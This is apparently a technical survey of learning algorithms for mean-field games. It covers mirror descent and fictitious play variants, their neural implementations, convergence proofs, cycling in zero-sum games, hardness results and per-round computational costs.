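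When τ = 1, setting β to 0.9 gives a bonus of weight 0.1, and setting it to 0.99 gives a weight of 0.01. We saw the effect of bonuses of these sizes in the two-bar example. The bias also grows with τ. When τ = 50, a β of 0.99 gives a bonus of weight 0.5, so the small steps that come with a large τ need a β even closer to 1.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) clips probabilities at 10^(−6) instead of using β, so the logarithm never falls below about −13.8. Unlike β, clipping does not change an equilibrium that plays every action with probability above 10^(−6).

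The cut-off also shortens the memory. In the band example, A's lead stops growing at 14.8 instead of reaching 50, and the share at A returns to 68% about 22 evenings after the band leaves, instead of about 74 evenings.

### Errors in the stored total

Before the Munchausen version, Julien Perolat and colleagues fitted the sum directly with NeuRD, a training loss from work on games with a few players. One network estimates the current Q-function, and another learns the sum. Laurière and colleagues object that this makes two approximation errors, one in the Q-function and one in the sum. The Munchausen version makes only one, because the same network learns the new values and holds the sum.

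| Method | Kept during training | What the networks approximate | Policy used at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play with stored replies | One network per round | Each reply | A random draw from all replies |
| D-AFP | A growing buffer, a reply network and an average-policy network | Each reply and the average policy | The average-policy network |
| Mirror descent with NeuRD | A value network and a network of totals | The Q-function and its sum | Softmax of the totals |
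| D-MOMD | The current and previous networks | The Q-function and its sum together | Softmax of the latest network |

Errors still accumulate when they come from a single source. If the network in round i is off by eⁱ, that error enters the next policy, its logarithm, and then the next training target. After k rounds, the network holds the sum of Qⁱ + eⁱ over all rounds, up to a shift that is the same for every action.

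An isolated error does little lasting harm if later payoffs correct it. In the two-bar example, if A's lead is too large, more people go to A, which lowers its payoff and shrinks the lead. But a constant error persists. If the network always overestimates A's payoff by 0.02, the crowd settles at m = 0.66, where the estimated payoffs are equal but the true exploitability is 0.013.

In D-AFP, by contrast, a single bad reply makes up only 1/k of the average after k rounds. The average-policy network is refitted to the whole buffer each round, so a poor fit in one round need not carry over to the next. But any error in the last fit directly affects the final policy.

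### Policies that take the population as an input

If the starting distribution is known, the mean field follows a fixed course, so a policy needs only time and the player's own state as inputs. When the starting distribution varies, the best action also depends on where the other players are. A master policy takes the current mean field as an additional input and is an equilibrium policy for every starting distribution. A table cannot hold such a policy exactly, because the mean field varies continuously. Sarah Perrin and colleagues introduced master policies in 2022 and trained them with fictitious play.

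Wu and colleagues use a version of D-MOMD to train a network that takes the time step, the player's state and a histogram of the population, which has 121 entries on an 11 × 11 grid. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units in the main experiments. In each round, the method first computes how the population evolves from each of five starting distributions. It then empties the buffer of past moves and refills it with moves from all five cases.

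The buffer can be emptied because the network already stores the sum, but the starting distributions must still be mixed within each round. When the buffer was too small, the network forgot some of these distributions and performed poorly.

Wu and colleagues also change the evaluation step. Laurière and colleagues compute future values under the previous round's policy, while Wu and colleagues use the policy that the network is currently learning, which they say makes training more stable. Better decisions late in the game also affect earlier ones sooner. In the earlier example of choosing between staying at home and walking into town, going out overtakes staying at home after four updates instead of six. However, the method is no longer exactly the mirror descent of the equivalence proof, which evaluates the old policy.

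Wu and colleagues tested the trained policies on starting distributions not used in training. Exploitability after 200 rounds, rounded to whole numbers, was as follows.

| Game | Fictitious play, population-blind | Fictitious play, population as input | D-MOMD of Laurière and colleagues | Method of Wu and colleagues, population-blind | Method of Wu and colleagues, population as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
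| Spreading out in one room | 135 | 85 | 176 | 163 | 78 |
| Spreading out in four rooms | 146 | 73 | 167 | 160 | 60 |
| Beach bar | 83 | 40 | 81 | 62 | 22 |
| Linear-quadratic game | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the two spreading games, giving the policy the population as an input matters more than the choice of method. In the one-room game, adding this input lowers the exploitability of Wu and colleagues' method from 163 to 78, while replacing fictitious play with mirror descent lowers it only from 85 to 78. The choice of method matters more in the beach bar game, where mirror descent nearly halves the exploitability.

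In the linear-quadratic game, players want to be near the average position. Population-blind policies reach zero exploitability, while policies that take the population as an input do not. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving is so small that a blind policy can send all players to the same spot from any starting distribution, and that this outcome is an equilibrium.

None of the policies was close to equilibrium in the other three games. Exploitability was much higher on new starting distributions than on those used in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too little training data. With 30 starting distributions, a network with 64 units per layer did not converge, so they used 256. When new groups joined a crowd of 500 during the game, the crowd still spread out evenly with 200 new players, but not with 2,500.

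Random events that affect everyone also make it impossible to predict how the population will change, even if its starting state is known. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) notes that policies based only on a player's own state are suboptimal in such games. To account for these events, Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, add the events' history to the network's inputs, with zeros for future steps.

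The policy may not need the whole history. According to *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026), if the common noise depends only on its previous value, the current noise and mean field determine the next mean field under a given policy. Wu and colleagues include the whole history because changes in the noise are hard to distinguish in practice.

They tested the method on a beach bar that may close midway through the game and on a linear-quadratic game in which a current pushes the whole crowd sideways. In the second test, the crowd still gathered around its centre while drifting with the current. They sketched a convergence argument for games where crowding lowers the reward for every realisation of the noise, but left a full proof to future work.

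### Continuous states and actions

Continuous states cause little difficulty because a network can take real numbers as inputs. Continuous actions are harder for mirror descent because the softmax requires the integral of exp(Q̃(x, a)/τ) over all actions, which usually has no closed form. Fictitious play avoids this integral because standard reinforcement-learning methods for continuous actions can train its best responses.

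Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*. They train each best response with soft actor-critic or proximal policy optimisation, two such methods, and fit one network to the average policy as in D-AFP. A third network, a conditional normalising flow, learns the population over time. It transforms a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into the population at time t through invertible steps, so one can both sample players and compute the density at any point.

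The density matters when the reward depends on crowding at the player's exact location. Without the flow, one has to estimate the density by smoothing the positions of simulated players, which changes the game slightly. In a game where a crowd spreads through four rooms, the flow generated 5,000 sample paths more than ten times as fast as simulation. The flow improved speed and the accuracy of the density, but final exploitability was similar to that of the simpler versions without a flow.

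With continuous actions, the average policy raises a difficulty that D-AFP does not have with discrete actions. The network of Magnino and colleagues outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. If half the replies move left by 0.3 and half move right by 0.3, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Its most likely action is to stand still, which no reply does. More data would not fix this, because a Gaussian has only one peak.

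Magnino and colleagues also give a bound on exploitability after k rounds. Let b_i be the shortfall of the i-th reply, s_i the error of the fitted average policy and d_i the error of the fitted population. For some constants C₀, C₁ and C₂, the bound is

C₀ · d₀ + (1/k) · Σ_i [i · b_i + C₁ · (s_i + d_i) + C₂/(i − 1)],

with i running from 2 to k. Steady errors in the average policy and the population add a constant. But if every reply falls short by the same amount b, the first term in the brackets contributes about kb/2, so the bound grows with the number of rounds. It stays bounded if the replies become more accurate at a rate of about 1/i.

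The theorem's two stated conditions are that rewards change at a bounded rate with the population and that the population changes at a bounded rate with the policy. If these were enough, exploitability would fall at least as fast as (log k)/k when all errors are zero. In rock-paper-scissors played by a population, which meets both conditions, it falls only as k^(−1/2), so the theorem must need a further assumption, for example that the best reply changes gradually with the population.

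### Using the last policy

Laurière and colleagues found that D-MOMD performed better than D-AFP in all five of their games. It also needs no growing buffer, and its latest network can be used as the final policy, but only if the current policy converges. At the two bars with α = 5, the crowd alternates between two shares, and training might stop at either one, though neither is close to the equilibrium. Recovering the average policy from neural networks would require a buffer and a second network, as in D-AFP.

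The policies of plain mirror descent also fail to settle in two-player zero-sum games at any step size, so a neural version has to store an average or add regularisation, for example by setting β below 1. D-AFP's average-policy network needs only the average of the best responses to settle, not the best responses themselves.

Tracking exploitability during training shows whether the latest policy is safe to use. If exploitability keeps oscillating instead of falling, increasing τ makes each step smaller and may stop the oscillation.

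## Which games each method provably solves

Mirror descent saves storage only if its latest policy ends up near an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues proved that it does in continuous learning time, for games where the crowding effect is strict for any two different populations. Their proof shows that the divergence of the current policy from an equilibrium policy keeps falling.

### A divergence that keeps falling

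In continuous time, each cumulative total y grows at a rate equal to the current Q-value, and the policy is always the softmax of the totals. Let π* be an equilibrium policy and μ* the population it produces. The divergence is

H = Σ_n Σ_x μ*ₙ(x) · KL(π*ₙ(· | x) ‖ πₙ(· | x)).

H weights each state by the share of the equilibrium population that visits it. It is never negative, and it is zero when π agrees with π* in every state that this population visits.

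The logarithm of a softmax probability is the action's total minus h*(y), so each KL term equals h*(y) − ⟨π*, y⟩ plus a constant. The gradient of h* is π, and y changes at the rate Q. Therefore

dH/dt = Σ_n Σ_x μ*ₙ(x) · ⟨πₙ − π*ₙ, Qₙ⟩,

where Q is the Q-function of π against its own population μ^π.

Most of this sum cancels. The product ⟨πₙ, Qₙ⟩ is the value Vₙ(x) of following π from state x onwards. The product ⟨π*ₙ, Qₙ⟩ is the value of using π* for one step and π afterwards, which is an immediate reward plus the expected Vₙ₊₁ at the next state. A player who always follows π* has the state distribution μ*, so the Vₙ₊₁ from step n cancels the Vₙ₊₁ from step n + 1. Only the value of π at the start and the rewards that π* collects remain:

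dH/dt = J(π, μ^π) − J(π*, μ^π).

The cancellation works only if a player following π* has the distribution μ* even when everyone else plays π, so the transitions must not depend on the crowd. This excludes games like the epidemic.

H falls whenever π* would earn more than π against the current crowd. However, the definition of an equilibrium only makes π* the best policy against μ*. Adding and subtracting the rewards against μ* splits the rate into two terms:

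dH/dt = [J(π, μ*) − J(π*, μ*)] + M(π, π*),

M(π, π′) = J(π, μ^π) + J(π′, μ^π′) − J(π, μ^π′) − J(π′, μ^π).

The bracket is the payoff of π minus the payoff of π* against the equilibrium crowd. It cannot be positive because π* is a best response to that crowd. The crowding term M cannot be positive in a monotone game.

Either term alone can make H decrease. In the two-bar game, everyone earns 0.65 against the equilibrium crowd, so the shortfall is always zero and dH/dt = M = −2(m − 0.65)². In the game of staying at home or walking into town, the crowd does not affect rewards, so M is zero and H decreases only because of the shortfall.

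H could still stop falling too early if both terms reached zero away from an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues rule this out by assuming that M(π, π′) is negative whenever π and π′ produce different populations, and zero when they produce the same one. Then, if both terms are zero, π produces the equilibrium population and earns as much against it as π* does. So π is a best response to its own population, and therefore an equilibrium policy. This means the policy converges to the set of equilibria. The set may contain several policies, for example if people can swap places without losing reward, but they all produce the same population. The theorem also covers several interacting populations, with H summed over them, and games with common noise.

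The theorem gives no rate. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, list a continuous-time error of order 1/t for the paper by Perolat and colleagues, but that rate comes from the paper's theorem on fictitious play. In the two-bar game, H shrinks roughly like e^(−0.91t) near the equilibrium. Convergence is much slower in some other strictly monotone games. If the payoff is 2 − m at A and always 1 at B, everyone is at A in equilibrium and the two payoffs are equal. The share q at B obeys dq/dt = −q²(1 − q), so it falls only like 1/t.

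### Policies that circle

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second gets the opposite payoff. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2. The game fits the framework of Perolat and colleagues if two populations replace the players and each person faces a random member of the other population.

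Both terms of dH/dt are always zero in this game. Every policy earns zero against the equilibrium population, so there is no shortfall. One population's gain is the other's loss, so M is zero too. H therefore never changes, and the two policies circle around the equilibrium. Suppose the first population shows heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The second moves towards tails to avoid matches, which makes heads a losing choice for the first. The first then moves towards tails as well, the second moves back towards heads, and eventually both return to where they started.

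Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that this behaviour is general in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds for any regulariser, even if the players use different ones, so replacing the softmax does not help. It also holds in networks where each player plays zero-sum games against its neighbours.

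Continuous mirror descent also circles when a single population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself. M is zero for every pair of policies in this game, and the population's policy moves around the even three-way split. Continuous-time fictitious play, a best-response method, converges in such games because its 1/t theorem requires only M ≤ 0. Fictitious play therefore has the broader guarantee in continuous time, although only for the average population.

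### What discrete steps do to the proof

Discrete mirror descent changes H by

H^(k+1) − H^k = Σ_n Σ_x μ*ₙ(x) · [log Σ_a πₙ^k(a | x) · exp(αQₙ^k(x, a)) − α⟨π*ₙ, Qₙ^k⟩].

The logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average of the exponents, so the change in H over a discrete step is at least α times the continuous rate. A discrete step is therefore never better than the continuous rate predicts. For small α, the excess in each state is about α²/2 times the variance of the Q-values under the current policy. It never exceeds α²R²/8, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

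In matching pennies this excess is the whole change, so the circles become outward spirals. If the two populations start with probabilities of heads 0.6 and 0.5 and α = 0.5, the first stays at 0.6 in the first round because both of its actions earn zero. For the second, tails pays 0.4 more than heads, so its probability of heads falls to 0.450. The summed divergence from the equilibrium, H, rises from 0.0204 to 0.0254. After ten rounds H is 0.16, and the second population plays heads with probability 0.76. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that this method's policies move away from such equilibria in zero-sum games. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Near the equilibrium, H grows by a factor of 1 + α² per round, which is 25% for α = 0.5 and 1% for α = 0.1.

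In strictly monotone games, the continuous part lowers H, which can offset the excess. In the two-bar game, if the share at bar A is off by a small e, the continuous part lowers H by 2αe² and the excess raises it by 0.455α²e². The two are equal at α ≈ 4.4, the game's stability limit.

How strict the monotonicity is therefore determines the step size. Suppose that in matching pennies each person also loses c times the share of their own population that shows the same side. The game is then strictly monotone for every c > 0, and

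dH/dt = −2c · [(p − ½)² + (q − ½)²],

where p and q are the two populations' probabilities of heads. Continuous mirror descent converges to the equilibrium however small c is. The discrete version is stable near the equilibrium only if α is below c/(1 + c²/4). With c = 0.1 the limit is about 0.1, and α = 0.5 still spirals outward. The continuous theorem gives no warning of this, because its condition only asks for M to be negative and sets no minimum size.

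Shrinking the step size over time removes the need to know c. With α = 1/k in round k and bounded rewards, the total excess is finite because the sum of 1/k² is finite. The sum of 1/k is infinite, so if the continuous rate stayed below some negative number, H would eventually become negative, which is impossible. In a strictly monotone game with bounded, continuous rewards, H must therefore converge to zero. Convergence is slow because K rounds amount to only about ln K units of learning time. In the two-bar example, the error falls like K^(−0.455), so reducing it tenfold takes about 160 times as many rounds, compared with about ten times as many for fictitious play.

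### What the average guarantees

Even when the current policies circle or spiral, their average can be useful. The reason is a bound on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned in total by using the best fixed action in every round. The formula for the change in H also works when any fixed action replaces π*. In a one-shot game with |A| actions, the divergence from any action to the uniform starting policy is ln |A|. Adding up T rounds then gives

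regret ≤ ln |A|/α + αTR²/8.

With α = √(8 ln |A|/T)/R, the bound is R · √(T ln |A|/2), so regret per round is O(1/√T). This holds in any game, whatever the other players do.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the total exploitability of the two averaged policies equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds, T. Low regret per round therefore makes the averaged policies a near-equilibrium. In matching pennies, the bound on total exploitability is about 2.35/√T, so about 55,000 rounds guarantee a total of at most 0.01.

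A similar argument covers monotone mean-field games. Since M ≤ 0, for every round k and every policy π′,

J(π′, μ^π′) − J(π^k, μ^π′) ≤ J(π′, μ^k) − J(π^k, μ^k).

Averaged over the rounds, the right-hand side is at most the regret per round. The left-hand side becomes the gain of π′ over the visit-weighted average policy, measured against the population that π′ itself produces. If this gain is at most ε for every π′, the average policy has a Minty gap of at most ε.

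Exploitability instead measures gains against the average policy's own population. To convert one into the other, let π′ be the average policy with a small fraction s of some deviation mixed in. The gain from the deviation is then at most ε/s + Cs, where C depends on how quickly rewards change with the population. Choosing s to minimize this bound gives 2√(Cε). If regret per round is of order 1/√T, the general bound on exploitability is therefore only of order T^(−1/4).

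Outside monotone games, the average policy may be far from any equilibrium, but low regret still makes the record of play a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* treats the record as a recommendation scheme, in which a mediator picks one past round at random and recommends that round's policies to the whole population. The average regret equals what a player could gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator.

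Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak form of stability. Suppose a mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and tells everyone in a crowd to play it. Everyone earns zero, and a player who commits in advance to any fixed action also earns zero on average, so the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But when everyone plays rock, anyone who knew it could earn 1 by playing paper. Every scheme in which the three actions are equally common on average is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the game has only one Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas, 2026) notes that infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria can coexist with a unique mean-field equilibrium, and that some games have coarse correlated equilibria but no mean-field equilibrium.

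The formula for dH/dt rules this out in games that meet the condition of Perolat and colleagues. In these games, π* earns strictly more than any non-equilibrium policy π against the population μ^π. If a mediator ever recommended such a policy, a player could gain by ignoring the mediator and playing π* instead, so every coarse correlated equilibrium consists only of Nash equilibria. At the two bars with α = 5, the average visitor earns about 0.55, but a person who always went to the same bar would earn 0.65, so the record of play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. Regret per round does not vanish there because the step size is large and fixed.

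When a game has many such equilibria, the method of Campi and colleagues looks for the one that is best by a separate criterion, such as total welfare. A mediator chooses a scheme of recommendations, and a penalty rises as long as players could gain by ignoring them. After N rounds, the error of the averaged scheme is of order 1/√N, without any monotonicity condition. The proof assumes that the best deviation is always unique, and the method must find that deviation, so it still has to solve a best-response problem.

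Averaging also brings back the storage problem that D-AFP faces with neural networks. D-AFP's second network would not solve it for coarse correlated equilibria, because it would lose the correlation between players' actions. Suppose people choose between bars A and B and like company. If a mediator tosses a coin to send everyone to A or everyone to B, each person earns 1. A network fitted to both recommendations would send half the crowd to each bar, and each person would earn 0.5.

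### Correcting the step

The exact proximal-point step avoids overshooting because it uses the payoffs after the step, but computing them requires solving a regularised game. Galina Korpelevich's 1976 extragradient method instead estimates them by taking a trial step and evaluating the payoffs there. It then uses those payoffs to step from the original point. Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox method does the same with mirror-descent steps.

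In matching pennies, the trial step from (0.6, 0.5) with α = 0.5 leads to (0.6, 0.450), where the first population loses on average by showing heads. The actual step starts again from (0.6, 0.5) but uses the payoffs at the trial point, and leads to about (0.576, 0.450). This reduces the divergence from 0.0204 to 0.0166, whereas the plain step raised it to 0.0254. Near the equilibrium, each such round cuts the divergence by about 19% but requires two payoff evaluations. Optimistic methods avoid the second evaluation by using the previous round's payoffs for the trial step, although their current policies can take arbitrarily long to converge.

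*Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria* (2026) applies the corrected step to static mean-field games and proves finite-iteration bounds without assuming strict monotonicity. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to continuous-time games. For a fixed crowd, one player's problem is a linear program over occupation measures, which are joint distributions of states and actions over time, with the forward equation as a constraint. A multiplier on this constraint replaces the value function.

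Each round updates both unknowns:

1. The occupation measure shifts by an exponential factor towards state-action pairs with lower cost, where the cost includes the expected change in the multiplier.
2. The multiplier changes according to how far the occupation measure violates the forward equation.

The method does not solve a control problem or compute the value of the current policy in any round. But the terms that link the measure and the multiplier cancel, like the payoffs in a zero-sum game, so simple simultaneous updates can fail to converge even for an ordinary single-player problem. The method needs the trial step for this reason.

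For bounded, monotone costs that change at a bounded rate with the population, the averaged measure after K rounds has a Minty gap of order 1/K. This average may slightly violate the forward equation, so Bayraktar and colleagues keep its action probabilities and recompute the population from the starting distribution. With finitely many states and actions and a starting distribution that is positive everywhere, the corrected average has an exploitability of order 1/√K. The guarantee again concerns an average, so a neural version would have the same storage problem.

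Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, obtain a rate for the current iterate. Their unknown is the whole occupation measure ρ, with one entry for each time step, state and action. If transitions do not depend on the crowd, the forward equation is linear in ρ, so the feasible measures form a convex polytope K. Let F(ρ) be the list of negative rewards −r(x, a, μₙ). Then ρ* is an equilibrium exactly when

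⟨F(ρ*), ρ − ρ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every ρ in K,

which means that no feasible behaviour earns more against the equilibrium crowd. Monotonicity of the game makes F a monotone operator, and optimisation theory has methods for such operators. Plain projected steps can circle, so Aydın and colleagues add a pull towards the starting point ρ⁰, called an anchor:

ρ^(k+1) = Proj_K[(1 − β_k)ρ^k + β_kρ⁰ − α_kF(ρ^k)],

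where Proj_K is the nearest point in K, α_k = 1/(L√(k + γ)), β_k = γ/(k + γ), γ ≥ 2, and L bounds how fast F changes. With γ = 2 the anchor has weight 1 in round 0 and 2% in round 98.

The iterates converge to the equilibrium occupation measure closest to ρ⁰, even if there are many equilibria, and no regularisation bias remains. The proof requires rewards that change at a bounded rate with the crowd. After T rounds, the distance from satisfying the equilibrium condition is at most

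25γ · √(2N) · |X||A| · L_r/√(T − 1 + γ),

where N is the number of time steps, |X| and |A| count the states and actions, and L_r is the rate at which rewards change with the crowd. Exploitability is at most √(2N) times this distance, so it also falls like 1/√T.

The constant in the bound is large. Aydın and colleagues give a game with two time steps, three states and two actions, in which people walk to one of two places and lose reward in proportion to the crowd there. With L_r = 1 and γ = 2, the bound is about 600/√T, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 3.6 billion rounds. They also prove that the 1/√T rate is unavoidable for this method, because the pull towards the start shrinks like 1/k while the steps shrink like 1/√k, and the two balance at an offset of order 1/√k from the equilibrium. In the same game, mirror descent with α = 1 halves a small error in every round. The anchored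 method has the stronger general guarantee, but mirror descent can be far faster in games that suit it.

The table lists what the theorems establish. Except for contractive and potential games, they all assume that transitions do not depend on the crowd.

| Method | Games covered | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | Contractive | Current population | Geometric |
| Fictitious play, continuous time | Monotone | Average population | Exploitability of order 1/t |
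| Fictitious play, discrete rounds | Concave potential with convex movement costs | Average | 1/k |
| Mirror descent, continuous time | Monotone, with M < 0 for different populations | Current policy | None |
| Regularised mirror descent | Monotone | Current policy, to the regularised equilibrium | Exponential, with tiny steps |
| Exact proximal point | Monotone, though the proof is incomplete for some games | Current policy | None |
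| Mirror-prox | Monotone | Corrected average | Exploitability of order 1/√K |
| Anchored projection | Monotone | Current occupation measure | Exploitability of order 1/√T |

### Why no method covers every game

Yardim and colleagues proved that without such structure, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. A typical example is to find another endpoint in a huge network of one-way paths, given a node where one path starts. Every node has at most one way in and one way out, so that path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

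One of the proofs turns any two-player game into a mean-field game with two time steps. Half the crowd represents the first player and half the second. In the first step, each person moves to a state representing one of their player's actions. In the second step, they receive the payoff of that action against the choices of the other half. An equilibrium of this mean-field game gives an equilibrium of the two-player game, which is PPAD-complete to find when the players' interests are not opposed.

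The construction also shows where monotonicity fails. Let A and B be the two players' payoff matrices. For any two crowds, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in how the first and second halves choose their actions. The monotonicity sum is proportional to d₁ᵀ(A + B)d₂. In zero-sum games A + B is zero, so the sum vanishes and the mean-field game is monotone. In most other games, some pair of crowds makes the sum positive, which violates monotonicity.

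The problem is hard even with two time steps and transitions that do not depend on the crowd. For rewards built from arithmetic, maxima and minima, it is hard even at a fixed accuracy. For linear rewards, as in the two-player construction, the required accuracy ε is part of the input, so an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with 1/ε remains possible.

Stationary games, where the equilibrium population must stay constant over time, are harder still. If transitions depend on the population, finding a population that stays constant under a fixed policy is PPAD-complete. Evaluating a policy can then be as hard as finding an equilibrium, so mirror descent loses its main advantage over best-response methods.

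Crowd-dependent transitions can also make the mean-field equilibrium less useful in games with finitely many players. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which small random imbalances between two groups grow at every other step. With T time steps, a player can gain an amount proportional to T by deviating from the mean-field equilibrium, unless there are at least on the order of 2^T players. When transitions do not depend on the crowd, this gain is at most of order T³/√N with N players.

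Mean-field PSRO converges without monotonicity, but it may have to add exponentially many policies, so its convergence is consistent with the hardness result. That result concerns the worst case, and some non-monotone games are easy. For example, when people prefer the fuller of two bars, fictitious play and mirror descent both find an equilibrium from almost any initial split of the crowd.

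## Computation and samples per update

When both approaches can solve a game, the choice between them also depends on how much computation and how many samples each round takes. In discounted games with an infinite horizon, evaluating a policy takes less work than computing a best response because evaluation avoids a loop over actions. This is a common argument for mirror descent, but it is wrong for finite-horizon games with a known model. Evaluation can also take less work when players learn from samples, though for a different reason.

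### Counting the operations

In a game with S states, A actions and a known table of transition probabilities, policy evaluation and best-response computation both work backward in time. At each time step, they reduce the next step's Q-values to one number per state, then average these numbers over the possible next states. Policy evaluation gets each state's number by averaging over actions, which takes A multiplications, while a best response takes the maximum, which takes A − 1 comparisons. In both recursions, averaging over next states takes S multiplications for each state and action, or S²A per time step.

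With 100 states and 5 actions, averaging over next states takes 50,000 multiplications per time step. Evaluation adds 500 multiplications and the best response adds 400 comparisons, so the totals differ by about 0.2%. If each action can lead to only five neighbouring states, the totals fall to about 3,000 operations for evaluation and 2,900 for the best response.

The argument holds for a deterministic policy, whose value depends on one action per state, but not for mirror descent. Mirror descent plays a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability, and its update needs the value of every action anyway.

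The forward equation takes less computation in fictitious play than in mirror descent. A deterministic best response uses one action per state, so computing its population takes 10,000 multiplications per time step in the same example. A softmax policy spreads players over all five actions, which takes 50,000. In total, a round of mirror descent needs about 100,000 multiplications per time step and a round of fictitious play about 60,000, so mirror descent can finish sooner only if it needs fewer rounds.

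### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, the recursion has no last step to start from. In a stationary game, the value V of a policy solves

V = r_π + γ · P_π · V,

where r_π and P_π are the rewards and transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions. This is one linear system, which Gaussian elimination solves with about S³/3 multiplications. For 100 states and 5 actions that is 333,000. Forming P_π and computing the Q-values add about 50,000 each, for a total of 433,000.

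The Bellman equation for a best response contains a maximum, which makes it nonlinear, so solvers have to iterate. Value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of γ with each sweep of the optimal recursion. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 688 sweeps, or 34 million multiplications. Single-player policy iteration solves a linear system at every step and takes about 1.9 million multiplications if it needs five steps. In this example, evaluating a fixed policy takes between 4 and 80 times fewer multiplications than these methods.

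Online mirror descent's computational advantage over fictitious play shrinks in later rounds. By then, the average population in fictitious play barely changes between rounds, so the previous best response is a good starting guess and one step of policy iteration may be enough to update it. Measuring exploitability in every round also removes the advantage, because it requires computing a best response.

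### Learning from samples

If the model is unknown, players can estimate Q-values from observed moves. Temporal-difference (TD) learning evaluates a policy this way. After a move from x to x′ with action a and reward r, followed by action b, it sets

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β · (r + γ · Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)),

where β is a learning rate. Q-learning, which looks for a best response, replaces Q(x′, b) with the maximum over b. The two updates again take almost the same work, but they need different data.

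Agents generate data for evaluating the current policy simply by following it, so 1,000 agents yield 1,000 useful trajectories per episode. Computing a best response may require data on states and actions that the population avoids. Some agents then have to deviate to try them, and if many deviate at once, they change the population. Evaluation has a milder form of this problem because mirror descent also needs the values of rare actions, so sample-based versions keep every action's probability away from zero.

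In *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019) estimated how many steps it takes to learn a best response. They cite speedy Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that needs on the order of ln(K)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) steps to learn the optimal values to accuracy ε, where K is the number of state-action pairs and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the term 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million.

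In their own experiment, players on a ring chose a continuous velocity and avoided crowds. A deep reinforcement-learning algorithm learned the best responses from 30,000 trajectories of 300 steps, or nine million moves. Each round of fictitious play used another three million moves to estimate the average population. The resulting population distribution closely matched a known solution of a slightly different, continuous-time version of the game.

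### Policy mirror ascent

The algorithm in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2023) avoids learning a best response in every round. It also needs no population oracle, a simulator that returns the next state and reward for any population the algorithm specifies. Such an oracle is hard to build in practice. On a real road network, for example, someone would have to place all the drivers in a chosen configuration before each experiment, whereas this algorithm controls only the agents' policies.

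The method is for stationary games with a bonus h for randomness, such as λ times the entropy. In every state, the new policy is the distribution u that maximises

⟨u, q⟩ + h(u) − (1/2η) · ‖u − π^k‖²,

where q lists the values of the actions under the current policy π^k, against the population that eventually settles if everyone follows π^k. The search covers only distributions whose bonus is close enough to the largest possible one. The penalty uses squared Euclidean distance because Yardim and colleagues found continuity hard to prove for general divergences. Whatever the step size η, the update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium of the regularised game.

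Let ρ be the curvature of h, which equals λ for the entropy bonus, and let L bound how fast q changes with the policy, including the effect of the population. The distance between any two policies then shrinks in each round by a factor below

L/ρ + 1/(ηρ).

The update is therefore a contraction if ρ > L and η > 1/(ρ − L). Ordinary mirror descent needs small steps to be stable, but this theorem requires large ones because the bonus keeps the update stable. As η grows, the distance penalty vanishes and, with an entropy bonus, the update approaches Boltzmann policy iteration.

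In the two-bar game, that limiting update is a contraction only for λ above ½. At λ = ½ it leads to about 57% of the crowd at A, where the true exploitability is 0.064. With the distance penalty, the update can converge with a smaller bonus than the theorem allows. At λ = 0.1, the update without the penalty oscillates with growing amplitude near the regularised equilibrium. With the penalty and η = 2, it multiplies a small error by −0.70 each round and converges.

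A second condition makes the population settle. Suppose the next-state distribution changes by at most K_s when only the player's state changes, by at most K_a when only the action changes, and at a rate of at most K_μ as the crowd changes. The theorem requires

K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ < 1.

This rules out any game with an action that is certain to keep a player in place. Two players who stay put in different squares end up in different squares, so K_s = 2 and the left side is at least 1. To meet the condition on a grid, players would have to land on a random square more than half the time, whatever action they chose.

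### N agents and one trajectory

The sample-based version runs N agents with one shared policy:

1. The agents play for about log(1/ε) time steps, so that the population can settle.
2. One agent's latest move provides one TD update of the Q-values.
3. After about ε^(−2) such updates, all agents take one mirror-ascent step together.

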